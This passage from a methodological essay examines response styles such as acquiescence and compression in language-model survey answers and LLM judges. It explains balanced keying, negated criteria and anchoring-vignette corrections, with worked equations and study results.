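Fatigue is the easiest cause to rule out. Meyer and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, so fatigue could not build up over the 300 statements. They also varied whether models could see earlier questions, and response style still dominated either way. Long questionnaires can still affect models in other ways. Contreras describes earlier research in which models gave more socially desirable answers as a conversation included more questions, apparently because they could infer that someone was assessing their personality.

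Low effort is a limited explanation of human response styles. In *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, Alarcon and Lee (2022) used attention checks, response times and unusual answer patterns to detect carelessness among several hundred American online workers. Careless answering had only a modest overall relationship with midpoint and extreme responding, and the relationship varied with the measure and the scale. They suggest that a person with a response style may at least glance at whether a statement is positive or negative, while a careless person ignores it.

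By that standard, the five models that gave one number to every statement look careless. Four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a lack of ability is a more natural explanation than a lack of effort. For stronger models, the closest equivalent to effort is how much they reason before answering. More reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" in Huang's experiments, but it made judges only slightly less sensitive to the design of a rating scale.

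Politeness has a more plausible counterpart in sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which training on human preferences can encourage. If sycophancy were the main cause, most models should lean towards agreement, but Meyer and colleagues found leans in both directions on the personality inventory. The first audit gives sycophancy a little more support, since 29 of its 37 models agreed more than the employees did, but the average difference was only 0.24 standard deviations, and misread reversals could account for some of it.

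The language of a prompt might influence a model's response style much as culture influences a person's. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same profiles with the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English, the average answer to a statement moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 when they repeated the questionnaire in the same language. But translation can change the meaning of a statement as well as how a model uses the scale. Braun also found no consistent direction in the effects of wording in German and Polish.

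Preferences for answer labels or positions explain several of the results better than any of the explanations offered for human respondents. Models also leaned strongly toward one option when choosing between gambles labelled A and B, where there is no statement to agree with. The gamble evidence is partly confounded, because in one task the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, which can itself change a preference for risk. Huang's experiments are more direct evidence of label and position preferences because they varied words, positions and verdicts independently.

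Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "strongly agree" and 5 means "strongly disagree", could separate a preference for a number from a preference for agreement. A model biased toward high numbers would then switch from agreeing to disagreeing, while an acquiescent model would switch from high numbers to low ones. Meyer and colleagues did reverse the scale, and style still dominated the differences between models. Either preference could explain that result, since both would survive the reversal. Comparing each model's lean before and after the reversal would help distinguish them.

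It is also unclear which stage of training creates these preferences. Tjuatja and colleagues compared Llama 2 models before and after training on human feedback. The trained versions generally reacted less to the rewordings that sway people and more to misspellings, so the training did not make their reactions more human-like. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been trained this way. They doubt that this training explains the styles they found, but the two-sided pattern rules out only the possibility that it pushes every model in the same direction. Different developers' training could push their models in different directions.

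Training might also explain compression. In the second audit, newer generative models gave less varied answers than older ones. The median standard deviation was 46 percent of the human value for newer models and 56 percent for older ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that developers may be training assistants to give moderate answers. They did not test this, and the difference between older and newer models was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

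### From describing oneself to judging other work

All of these studies treat models as survey respondents, describing either themselves or a person they are imitating, and not as judges of outside work. The results would apply to judges only if a model's response bias came from the answer format rather than the strangeness of questions about itself, and if the bias persisted when the prompt contained the evidence needed for an answer. There are reasons to doubt both. A model asked whether "I like to go to parties" describes it has nothing to report, so a preference for a number or label can affect its answer more than when it has an essay to evaluate.

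The share of variation due to style would not carry over unchanged to judging. Suppose a group of models has a variance of 0.20 in style and 0.04 in personality. Style then explains 83 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.24) of the differences between them. If the same models judge essays whose quality has a variance of 1, style explains only 17 percent (0.20 ÷ 1.20) of the variation in the combined scores, ignoring noise and leniency. If a single model judges all the essays, a constant style explains none of the variation and leaves the ranking unchanged, though it can still push weak essays over a pass mark.

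The first audit contains a real example of the same effect. Within each of 31 models, answers to normal and reversed statements were negatively correlated, as they are in people. In the personality study, the correlation across models was positive. The two results are compatible because one model imitating many employees keeps roughly the same style while the employees' attitudes vary, so its answers differ mainly because of attitude. Similarly, a judge that scores many pieces of work keeps roughly the same style while the work varies.

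Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, come closer to judging because their models rated outside material. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is, and repeated every rating five times. The analysis divided the ratings into four parts:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here yᵢⱼₖ is the k-th rating of word i by model j, and μ is the overall average. The term τᵢ is the effect of the word shared across models, βⱼ is model j's tendency to rate all words high or low, ιᵢⱼ is model j's deviation on word i beyond that tendency and the shared effect, and εᵢⱼₖ is random variation. On average, the shared word effects accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and the word-specific deviations for 16.9 percent. The remaining 51 percent came from the models' general tendencies and random variation.

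General tendencies were substantial for ratings of morality, so models do rate outside material systematically high or low, at least on some qualities. However, βⱼ combines leniency with response style, and the study had no reversed question, such as how immoral each word is, to separate them. Adding or subtracting a constant to correct a judge also would not remove its particular opinions, which accounted for between 4.8 percent of the variance, for pleasantness, and 34.0 percent, for associations with gender.

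Contreras gives a reason not to predict a model's judging from its questionnaire answers. The 25 models' self-descriptions correlated on average at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour, while three LLM judges agreed with the human ratings much better, at 0.51. The judges rated statements that were randomly worded in either direction, so a constant tendency to agree would have mostly averaged out over the 100 samples of each model's behaviour. The judges could therefore have had response styles and still produced informative averages.

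On one quality, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions were closer to the LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than to human ratings (0.18), so judges and self-descriptions may share a bias that people don't have. The difference was only just significant, in a single test with no correction for the other qualities, but it is still a good reason to check judges against human ratings rather than models' self-descriptions.

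The evidence that a response tendency carries over to judging is strongest for compression, since LLM judges also compressed their scores for the clock drawings and most of the essay sets. The most direct check for agreement would be to give the same models a balanced questionnaire and a judging task with reversed criteria, and see whether the models that lean towards agreement in one also do so in the other.

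## Balanced keying: asking each question in both directions

Survey designers control acquiescence by wording half of a questionnaire's statements in favour of a quality and half against it, a practice called balanced keying. A developer can do the same with a judge's rubric. In the response equation, the expected rating is θ + b for a forward statement and 2m − θ + b for a reversed one, where θ is now the quality of the work as the judge sees it, including any leniency. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the style b, as it did for Anna and Ben, and adding them cancels θ. If R_f is the average forward rating and R_r the average reversed rating, then:

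estimated quality = m + ½(R_f − R_r)

estimated style = ½(R_f + R_r) − m

Suppose a judge rates the same answer several times on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings average 4.6 for "The answer is accurate" and 2.4 for "The answer contains errors". Half the difference is 1.1, and adding this to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives an estimated quality of 4.1. Half the sum is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the estimated style is +0.5. A developer who used only the first statement would record a quality of 4.6.

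Recoding gives the same result. Subtracting the reversed rating from 6 turns 2.4 into 3.6, and the average of 4.6 and 3.6 is 4.1. Averaging all the recoded ratings together removes the style bias only if the rubric has equal numbers of forward and reversed statements. If a share p of the statements is reversed, the average is θ + b(1 − 2p), so a rubric with one reversed statement in five keeps 60 percent of the bias. Averaging the ratings within each direction, then averaging the two results, removes the bias for any mixture. An equal split still gives the most precise estimate. With a noise standard deviation of 1 point per rating, the standard error is 0.32 with five statements in each direction and 0.40 with eight in one and two in the other.

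### Why one-sided rubrics look reliable

Developers may report Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a rubric's criteria measure the same thing. In its standardised form, alpha depends on the number of criteria k and the average correlation r between them:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose several judges score many answers on six criteria, all worded so that a higher rating favours the answer. Across the pooled scores, quality accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each rating, differences in the judges' styles for 30 percent and noise for 50 percent. Any two criteria then correlate at 0.5, which gives an alpha of 0.86. But quality accounts for only 34 percent of the variance in the six-criterion average.

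If the developer reverses three of the criteria and recodes them, criteria worded in opposite directions correlate at 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The average correlation falls to 0.14 and alpha to 0.49. Alpha falls because the styles now cancel, which also makes the average a better measure of quality, with 71 percent of its variance coming from quality.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 questionnaires and tasks given to language models. When all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The share of reversed items predicted the average correlation much better in models (−0.95) than in people (−0.41). Alpha should fall less for a judge's rubric, because real differences in quality also make the ratings correlate. A single judge's constant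 style doesn't inflate alpha at all.

### A procedure for a judge's rubric

1. Write an opposite for each criterion, with an antonym where possible. "The summary leaves out the main points" is a safer opposite of "The summary covers the main points" than a version with "does not cover".
2. Send the two versions in separate calls, so that the judge can't match its second rating to its first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores in the prompt compromise a judge's independence.
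3. Recode each reversed rating by subtracting it from the sum of the scale's end points, which is 6 on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. Average the ratings in each direction, then average the two results.
5. Report the style estimate alongside the quality estimate, both overall and for each pair of statements.

The procedure takes twice as many calls as asking each question once. But a developer who already runs each question twice to reduce noise can reverse one of the runs without adding calls, and the estimator averages out noise equally well.

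The separate style estimates for each pair help find faults in the rubric. A judge with about the same estimate on every pair probably has a general tendency to agree or disagree. If every judge has an unusual estimate on the same pair, the two statements in that pair are probably not exact opposites.

### Misreading reversed statements

The estimator assumes that respondents understand the reversed statements, but people often don't. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, counted how often people answered a statement and its reversal on the same side of the scale's midpoint. Across four experiments and a reanalysis of published data, this happened about 20 percent of the time, twice the level that was a problem in earlier simulations.

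Misreading has a different effect from acquiescence. Suppose a judge treats a reversed statement as a forward one in a share λ of cases. The estimator then gives:

estimated quality = m + (1 − λ)(θ − m)

estimated style = b + λ(θ − m)

With λ = 0.2 and no real response style, work of quality 4.5 gets an estimated quality of 4.2 and an estimated style of +0.3. Work of quality 1.5 gets 1.8 and −0.3. Misreading therefore pulls the quality estimates toward the middle of the scale and creates a false style that is positive for good work and negative for bad work. A developer can check for misreading by comparing the style estimates for clearly good and clearly bad work, because a real tendency to agree would be positive for both.

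Swain and colleagues found that response times and errors rose with the number of mental steps needed to compare a statement with one's own belief. Someone who is usually happy has to work harder to reject "I am rarely happy" than to accept "I am usually happy". Neither acquiescence nor inattention, the usual explanations for inconsistent answers, fitted these results. *Misresponse to survey questions* (2018), which recorded eye movements in one of its two studies, also concluded that difficulty may matter more, relative to inattention, than researchers had assumed.

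Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, give more weight to acquiescence and carelessness. They surveyed 306 British adults on self-esteem and 595 American adults on optimism, and measured acquiescence by how much people agreed with unrelated statements. The optimism study also included an attention check that told people not to choose any answer. Acquiescence and failing this check both predicted inconsistent answers to the optimism statements, but most of the inconsistency was unexplained, so difficulty could also be a cause.

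The inconsistency in these two studies was also fairly small, accounting for 8 to 9 percent of the variance in answers, while self-esteem or optimism accounted for seven to eight times as much. Weijters and colleagues recommend balanced scales based on this evidence. They also recommend scattering the statements among unrelated ones, or at least alternating their direction, so that people don't assume every statement points the same way. A judge given each statement in a separate call has no earlier statements on which to base that assumption.

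Other researchers are more sceptical. Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, gave 374 people the same test with all the items worded positively, all reversed, or mixed. The mixed version gave different average scores from the other two and reduced the variance. They describe a trade-off, since a one-sided test is open to acquiescence and a mixed one changes how people understand it. According to research reviewed by Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives (2020), in *To reverse or to not reverse Likert-type items*, reversed items may also act as "speed bumps" that encourage people to read more slowly, but that benefit probably doesn't extend to a model. The review *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys* (2012) supports continuing to use reversed items, but with caution.

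### Question-specific answer options

A survey can also avoid agreement scales altogether, for example by asking people to rate their health from "excellent" to "bad" instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, argue that this removes an unnecessary step. To say whether they agree with "I am usually happy", people must decide how often they are happy and then translate that frequency into a degree of agreement.

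The translation is also ambiguous. A person might disagree that they are "generally a happy person" because they are unhappy, because they are neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are always happy and "generally" understates it. The same problem affects rubric statements that describe a middle level of quality. A judge could disagree with "The explanation is adequate" because the explanation is poor or because it is excellent.

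Saris and colleagues compared the formats in the European Social Survey. In one experiment, covering 14 countries, two questions asked how often doctors treat patients as equals and how often they discuss treatments with them. The researchers estimated the share of variance in the answers that reflected the opinion itself. The shares were 0.76 and 0.74 when the options ran from "never" to "always". They fell to 0.40 and 0.37 when people rated their agreement with statements containing "usually", and to 0.18 and 0.20 when the statements contained "rarely".

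A third question, about whether doctors keep the truth from patients, gave poor results even with question-specific options, probably because patients don't know. A second experiment, in ten countries, asked people to rate statements about work from "not at all true" to "very true". The statements had average shares of 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.80 for question-specific options with the same number of categories. Belgium was the only country where the statements did better.

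Earlier comparisons had produced mixed results, but survey organisations have taken up question-specific options. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) reports that the American National Election Study had recently adopted them. The online guide *Acquiescence Bias* describes a related format from Zhang and Savalei. They wrote a separate sentence for each level of a trait, and people chose the one that fitted them best. This format, which resembles a rubric that describes each score, improved reliability.

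A judge's prompt can use the same approach by asking "How accurate is the answer?", with options from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The judge then has no statement to agree with or misread, although it may still favor high numbers or particular positions. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on half of the items, which could cancel such preferences without rewriting any statements. They had not tested this, and it could cause new errors if models tend to treat high numbers as praise. Question-specific options are a sensible default for scores, and reversed statements on a sample of the work can serve as a check.

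### How judges handle negated criteria

Language models also have trouble with negation. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that most of 17 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, did not consistently reverse their answers when the researchers reversed the meaning of a statement.

More recent models have similar problems. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the version without "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52 percent. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, so a judge may make this mistake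 even on easy cases. However, these questions are stranger than those in a normal rubric, since nearly every city is a correct answer.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed rubric criteria and found that LLM judges often failed to change their verdicts. The researchers could also predict verdicts to some extent from the criterion's text alone.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, changed the grammar of each criterion without changing its meaning. They wrote 12 criteria for conversations between a helper and a client, each in an affirmative and a negated version. For example, one negated criterion required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", which means the same as requiring a summary in the final turn. Each criterion also had a conditional version ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...")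 and an equivalent version with an exception. Six low-cost models applied all four versions, in Korean and in English, to 60 translated conversations and 144 short test cases.

With Korean rubrics, the models gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated versions in 14.1 percent of cases, and with English rubrics in 12.1 percent. For the conditional and exception versions, the figures were 14.9 and 11.0 percent. If two versions mean the same thing, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever they differ. A 14.1 percent rate of change therefore implies that at least 7 percent of all those verdicts were wrong. The rates on the short test cases, with both types of pair combined, varied greatly between models:

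| Judge | Verdicts that changed, Korean rubric | Verdicts that changed, English rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3% | 9.7% |

Random variation explains some of these changes. GPT-5.4 nano, which changed its verdict most often with Korean rubrics, was also the least consistent when it received the same prompt three times. But in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly reversed a negated rule. It correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but gave this as the reason for marking the negated Korean criterion as violated. A developer who checked only whether the explanation described the conversation accurately would miss this mistake.

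Adding examples to the rubric made the models agree more on negated criteria, but it did not close the gap between the languages. On the short Korean test cases, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated versions of a criterion 3.5 percent of the time with Korean rubrics and never with English ones. It also used more reasoning than the other models, so its size alone may not explain the improvement. Claude had written the criteria and test cases, which may have helped the Claude judges, and no human checked that the versions were equivalent.

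Han and Kim's negated criteria show how much error a "not" can add to a reversed criterion, particularly in a language other than English. They don't test balanced keying directly, because they require the same behaviour as the affirmative criteria.

### Tool-use decisions in both polarities

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* reversed the question itself. The researchers described a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule scored each case from −3 to +3 by how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the room. A model's threshold was the score at which it became more likely than not to say the tool should be used, so a positive threshold indicates caution.

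Sixteen models also answered three reversed versions of the question, which asked whether using the tool was unwise, a mistake or something to avoid. The researchers converted every answer into "use" or "don't use" before estimating the thresholds. A preference for the word "No" then raises the threshold for the original question and lowers it for the reversed ones. The average of the two thresholds is the model's threshold on the evidence, and half the difference between them is its preference for "No".

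For Qwen3.5-27B, the threshold was +3.07 for the original question, and the published figures imply an average of −3.41 for the reversed ones. Half the sum is −0.17 and half the difference is +3.24, so its apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for "No". For phi-4 the thresholds were +1.45 and +2.93. Its threshold on the evidence was therefore +2.19, and a slight preference for "Yes" had hidden some of its caution. (Thresholds beyond 3 are extrapolations, so only their sign is reliable.)

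Four of the 16 models looked cautious only because of a preference for "No", and the other 12 remained cautious after the correction. The researchers also tried five rewordings that kept the direction of the question, such as asking whether the tool was "appropriate". At least 15 of the 16 models still looked cautious under each rewording, so rewording the question without reversing it would not have exposed the preference.

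The three reversed wordings did not always give the same result. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B remained cautious when asked whether the tool was unwise or a mistake, but not when asked whether the person should avoid it. For two other models, none of the reversed wordings gave a usable threshold. A developer should therefore try more than one reversed wording before drawing conclusions about a judge's style.

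### Opposites that are not exact

Two statements can sound like opposites and still both be false. If a reply politely refuses a harmless request, a judge with no response style might give a 1 to both "The reply is helpful" and "The reply is harmful". The estimator would then return a quality of 3 and a style of −2, making a useless reply look average and an unbiased judge seem biased toward disagreement. Harmlessness is a separate quality from helpfulness and needs its own pair of statements. A closer opposite of "The reply is helpful" would be "The reply leaves the user no better off".

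The statements in the first example have a milder version of this problem. A long answer with one small mistake is mostly accurate but contains an error, so an unbiased judge could agree with both statements. Some of the estimated style of +0.5 might therefore come from the wording. "The answer is inaccurate" would be a better opposite, though even simple opposites are not always exact. Saris and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which positively and negatively worded questions did not produce complementary answers.

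### Biases that balancing leaves in place

Balanced keying removes the average effect of verdict attachment, Huang's term for a preference for the affirmative answer, however it is worded. The preference still distorts each answer, and if it is strong enough, the answers contain little information about the work being judged.

In Huang's logistic equation with s = 0.2, a respondent with a mild stance of 0.2 and no preference endorses a course of action 73 percent of the time in both wordings. With a preference of 1, the rates are 99.8 percent in one wording and 1.8 percent in the other, and the corrected stance, p₊ + p₋ − 1, falls from 0.46 to 0.02. Similarly, a judge that says "yes" to both "Is this correct?" and "Does this contain an error?" for every answer gives every answer the same corrected score.

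Leniency, a readiness to pass the work however the question is worded, survives the correction completely, because the estimator counts it as quality.

The ends of the scale also limit the correction. For work of quality 4.5, a judge with a style of +1 would give 5.5 on the original question and 2.5 on the reversed one, but the scale caps the first rating at 5. The estimator then returns a quality of 4.25 and a style of +0.75, both too low.

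Balanced keying also fails to correct extreme and midpoint responding, which change a rating's distance from the midpoint m. If a judge multiplies that distance by a, it rates work of quality θ as m + a(θ − m) on the forward question and m − a(θ − m) on the reversed one. The estimated quality is then m + a(θ − m), which is still distorted, and the estimated style is zero whatever the value of a. For work of quality 4, a judge that halves the distance gives ratings of 3.5 and 2.5, for an estimated quality of 3.5. A judge that doubles it gives 5 and 1, for an estimated quality of 5.

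## Anchoring vignettes: rating cases of known quality

A harsh judge scoring good work can give the same low scores as a fair judge scoring poor work, and reversing the question doesn't distinguish the two cases. One solution is to have both judges also score the same few cases, so that any consistent difference in those scores comes from the judges and not the work. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) developed this idea for surveys in which people rate their own lives by different standards.

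Their respondents first answered a question about themselves, then answered it about several hypothetical people, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. One survey asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Everyone in the vignettes lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and will probably win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, feels that no one in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

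The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. But 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. When King and colleagues measured everyone against the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher.

### The recoding rule

The simplest correction replaces each person's rating of themselves with its position among their ratings of the vignettes. Let y be the self-rating, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the ratings of three vignettes, from the lowest level to the highest. The recoded answer is one of seven ordered categories:

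1. y is below z₁
2. y equals z₁
3. y is between z₁ and z₂
4. y equals z₂
5. y is between z₂ and z₃
6. y equals z₃
7. y is above z₃

J vignettes produce 2J + 1 categories. For an LLM judge, y becomes the score of the target (the work under evaluation), and three anchor answers replace the vignettes.

Suppose judges A and B both give a target 4 out of 5. Judge A gave the anchors 2, 3 and 5, so the target falls in category 5, between the middle anchor and the best one. Judge B gave them 3, 4 and 5, so the target falls in category 4, level with the middle anchor. A therefore seems to have a higher opinion of the target than B, despite giving it the same score. The table applies the rule to every score the two judges could give.

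| Score of the target | Category for judge A (anchors 2, 3, 5) | Category for judge B (anchors 3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

Judge B can never put a target in category 5, because there is no whole number between 4 and 5. It may have judged the target slightly better than the middle anchor but rounded both to 4, in which case the two judges agree. A judge needs at least seven different scores to use all seven categories, so a five-point scale is too coarse for three anchors. A finer scale would help, provided the judge uses it for both anchors and targets.

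### Ties and reversed orders

When a rater gives two anchors the same score or puts them in the wrong order, more than one category can apply to the target. The software guide *anchors*, by Wand, King and Lau, then assigns the full range from the lowest to the highest category that applies. If a judge scores the anchors 3, 3 and 5 and the target 3, categories 2 and 4 both apply, so the recoded answer is 2 to 4. A target scored 4 would still fall in category 5, because the tie affects only targets that share the tied score.

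Reversals can cause bigger problems. If the worst, middle and best anchors get 4, 2 and 5 and the target gets 3, the target is below the worst anchor (category 1) and also between the middle and best anchors (category 5). The result is a range of 1 to 5, which gives almost no information about the target.

An analyst who wants to compare groups must decide how to count these ranges. Wand and colleagues describe four options:

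- Leave out the ambiguous cases.
- Divide each case equally among the categories in its range.
- Estimate the likely category from other information about the respondent.
- Assign the cases so that as many people as possible share a category, which shows how little the question might distinguish between them.

The four methods gave quite different results for a survey on political freedom. Only 773 of its 3,500 respondents gave the six vignettes at least two different ratings and never contradicted the intended order. That number rose to 1,246 when the researchers swapped the order within two neighbouring pairs, so some of the apparent mistakes came from the researchers' own ranking. If several language model judges reverse the same two anchors, a developer should likewise check the anchors before assuming the judges are wrong.

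### Estimating each rater's thresholds

King and colleagues also offer a statistical version, in which a rater forms a noisy impression of a case and turns it into a score using a set of thresholds. They illustrate thresholds with age. In a country with low life expectancy, people might call anyone over 40 elderly, while people elsewhere would call a 45-year-old middle-aged. In symbols:

the score is k if τₖ₋₁ < q + ε < τₖ

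Here q is the true level of the case, ε is random error, and τₖ (tau) is the threshold between scores k and k + 1. The model assumes that a rater applies the same thresholds to the vignettes as to the answer being corrected. Because each vignette has the same true level for everyone, systematic differences in how raters score it reflect differences in their thresholds. The model treats ties and reversals as noise, so they no longer produce wide ranges of possible answers.

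Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a score of 4 or more is then Φ(q − τ₃), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A developer has two judges score many anchors of equal quality, and sets that quality at 0. Judge A gives 16 percent of them a 4 or more, and judge B gives 50 percent, so the threshold τ₃ is 1 for A and 0 for B. Both judges then score a batch of targets that are equal in quality to one another. A gives 50 percent of them a 4 or more, and B gives 84 percent. Both results imply a quality of 1, even though B's scores are much higher.

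A survey respondent rates too few vignettes to estimate their own thresholds reliably, so King and colleagues predict thresholds from characteristics such as country, age and education. This also lets them give the vignettes to only some respondents. An LLM judge can score hundreds of anchors, so a developer could estimate the judge's thresholds directly.

In the China and Mexico survey, a standard model without vignettes put the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans, but the vignette model put them 0.36 below.

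A survey of eyesight in China and Slovakia included an eye test, so the models' results could be checked against measured vision. The standard model found no difference between the countries, while the vignette model found that the Chinese respondents had worse vision by 0.46 standard deviations. The eye test also showed worse vision among the Chinese respondents. Someone with normal vision could see from 10.8 metres what the average Chinese respondent could see from 6 metres. For the average Slovak respondent, the equivalent distance was 8.0 metres.

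If ratings rise in a straight line with quality, two anchors are enough for a much simpler correction:

corrected quality = (y − z_low) / (z_high − z_low)

The result is 0 for work as good as the low anchor and 1 for work as good as the high anchor. Leniency and acquiescence each add a constant to every score, and the subtractions cancel these constants. The division cancels any stretching or compression of the scale, which balanced keying can't correct. For example, a judge that halves every distance from the midpoint gives a 2 and a 4 to anchors of quality 1 and 5, and a 3.5 to a target of quality 4. The formula returns (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75, which corresponds to 4 on the original scale.

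The formula removes these biases together, so a developer can't use it to identify which of them the judge has. A third anchor can be used to check the straight-line assumption. Judge A places the middle anchor a third of the way from the worst to the best, and judge B places it halfway. Either rounding has moved the scores, one judge's scale is uneven, or the judges disagree about the middle anchor.

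### Two assumptions and how they fare in surveys

The method depends on response consistency, meaning that people use the answer categories the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It also depends on vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone sees a given vignette as representing the same level of the same quality, apart from random error.

King and colleagues found a failure of equivalence while testing questions about health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running 20 kilometres must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and would have rated that person as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

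*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested both assumptions with data from a World Health Organization study of people aged 50 and over at eight sites, in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. If equivalence holds, people should see the same distances between vignettes whatever their country, age, sex or education. The distances differed between countries for the vignettes about mobility (rated by 9,375 people) and for those about memory and learning (rated by 8,788).

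Within countries, the mobility vignettes passed in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India and failed in the other four. Sample size may explain part of this pattern. Three of the four sites that passed had between 105 and 213 respondents, while every site that failed had more than 1,000. India's result is stronger evidence for equivalence because it came from 1,307 respondents. With large samples, the test could also detect violations too small to matter much, and a graph of the mobility vignettes' estimated positions showed minimal differences between countries.

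Testing response consistency requires an independent measure of health. Three sites collected one, using walking speed, grip strength and tests of memory and verbal fluency, for about 300 to 400 people in total. At all three, people applied different thresholds to the vignettes than to themselves. This test assumes that the measurements capture everything relevant to a person's mobility or cognition, and a four-metre walk probably doesn't. Hirve and colleagues nevertheless concluded that they could not use the vignettes to compare these countries.

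Other surveys have produced mixed results. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, point out that a vignette can't describe someone's health as fully as people know their own, so people may use different criteria to rate the vignette and themselves. Replacing the text with pictures seemed to improve response consistency, but groups still interpreted the vignettes differently.

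### Whether a judge meets the assumptions

No published study appears to have applied King and colleagues' recoding rule or threshold model to LLM judges. Response consistency should be easier to achieve with a judge than with a survey respondent, because the judge's anchors and targets are both texts it is given, while a respondent rates themselves as well as the people in the vignettes. A developer can use the same prompt for both, and the judge has the full text of each. Response consistency could still fail if the anchors are short invented examples and the targets are long real ones, or if they cover different subjects.

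Vignette equivalence is the harder condition to meet. Anyone can see that Moses has less say than Alison, but a judge may fail to identify which of two answers to a chemistry question is right. Models also differ in how they rate particular items, and these differences accounted for about 17 percent of the variance in the word-rating study. Scoring one anchor many times won't remove them, so it is better to use several anchors at each level of quality.

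Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested whether judges could recognise good and bad anchors. Four small open-weight models rated a known correct answer and a known wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from three benchmarks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did this both with and without seeing the benchmark's correct answer.

| Prompt | Correct answers, average rating | Wrong answers, average rating | Gap |
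|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reference answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| With the reference answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

The judges gave a 4 or 5 to 97.5 percent of the correct answers when they had the reference, but to only 73.3 percent without it. The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger models would probably do better.

Guerra and colleagues then used the anchors in a statistical model that resembles King's. The model estimates each judge's severity and how well the judge distinguishes quality, and it fixes the wrong answers at −1.5 and the correct answers at +1.5 on the quality scale. Standard checks showed that the estimates had converged, but such checks can't detect when judges confuse good answers with bad ones.

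The main analysis used anchor ratings made with the reference answer, but the judges had rated the targets without it, which conflicts with response consistency. The straight-line formula places a target with an average rating of 3.5 at 74 percent of the way from the wrong answers to the correct ones if the judges rate the anchors without the reference answer, and at 58 percent if they have it. The anchors also came from the benchmarks, while the targets were answers of one to three sentences written by the same four models. A developer should score the anchors under the same conditions as the targets, even if this narrows the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong anchors, and use ratings made with a reference answer only to check that the anchors are sound.

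### A shared anchor set for conversations

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used anchors to put different judges' scores on a common scale. Their material was a collection of recorded conversations between strangers, whose answers to a survey afterwards gave each conversation a success score from 0 to 1. Four models scored the same conversations from 0 to 10. From 1,000 random candidate sets, the researchers looked for the 32 conversations that best aligned the judges' scores with the human ones. A new judge scores those 32, and a formula converts all its other scores:

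converted score = μ_h + (σ_h / σ_j)(x − μ_j)

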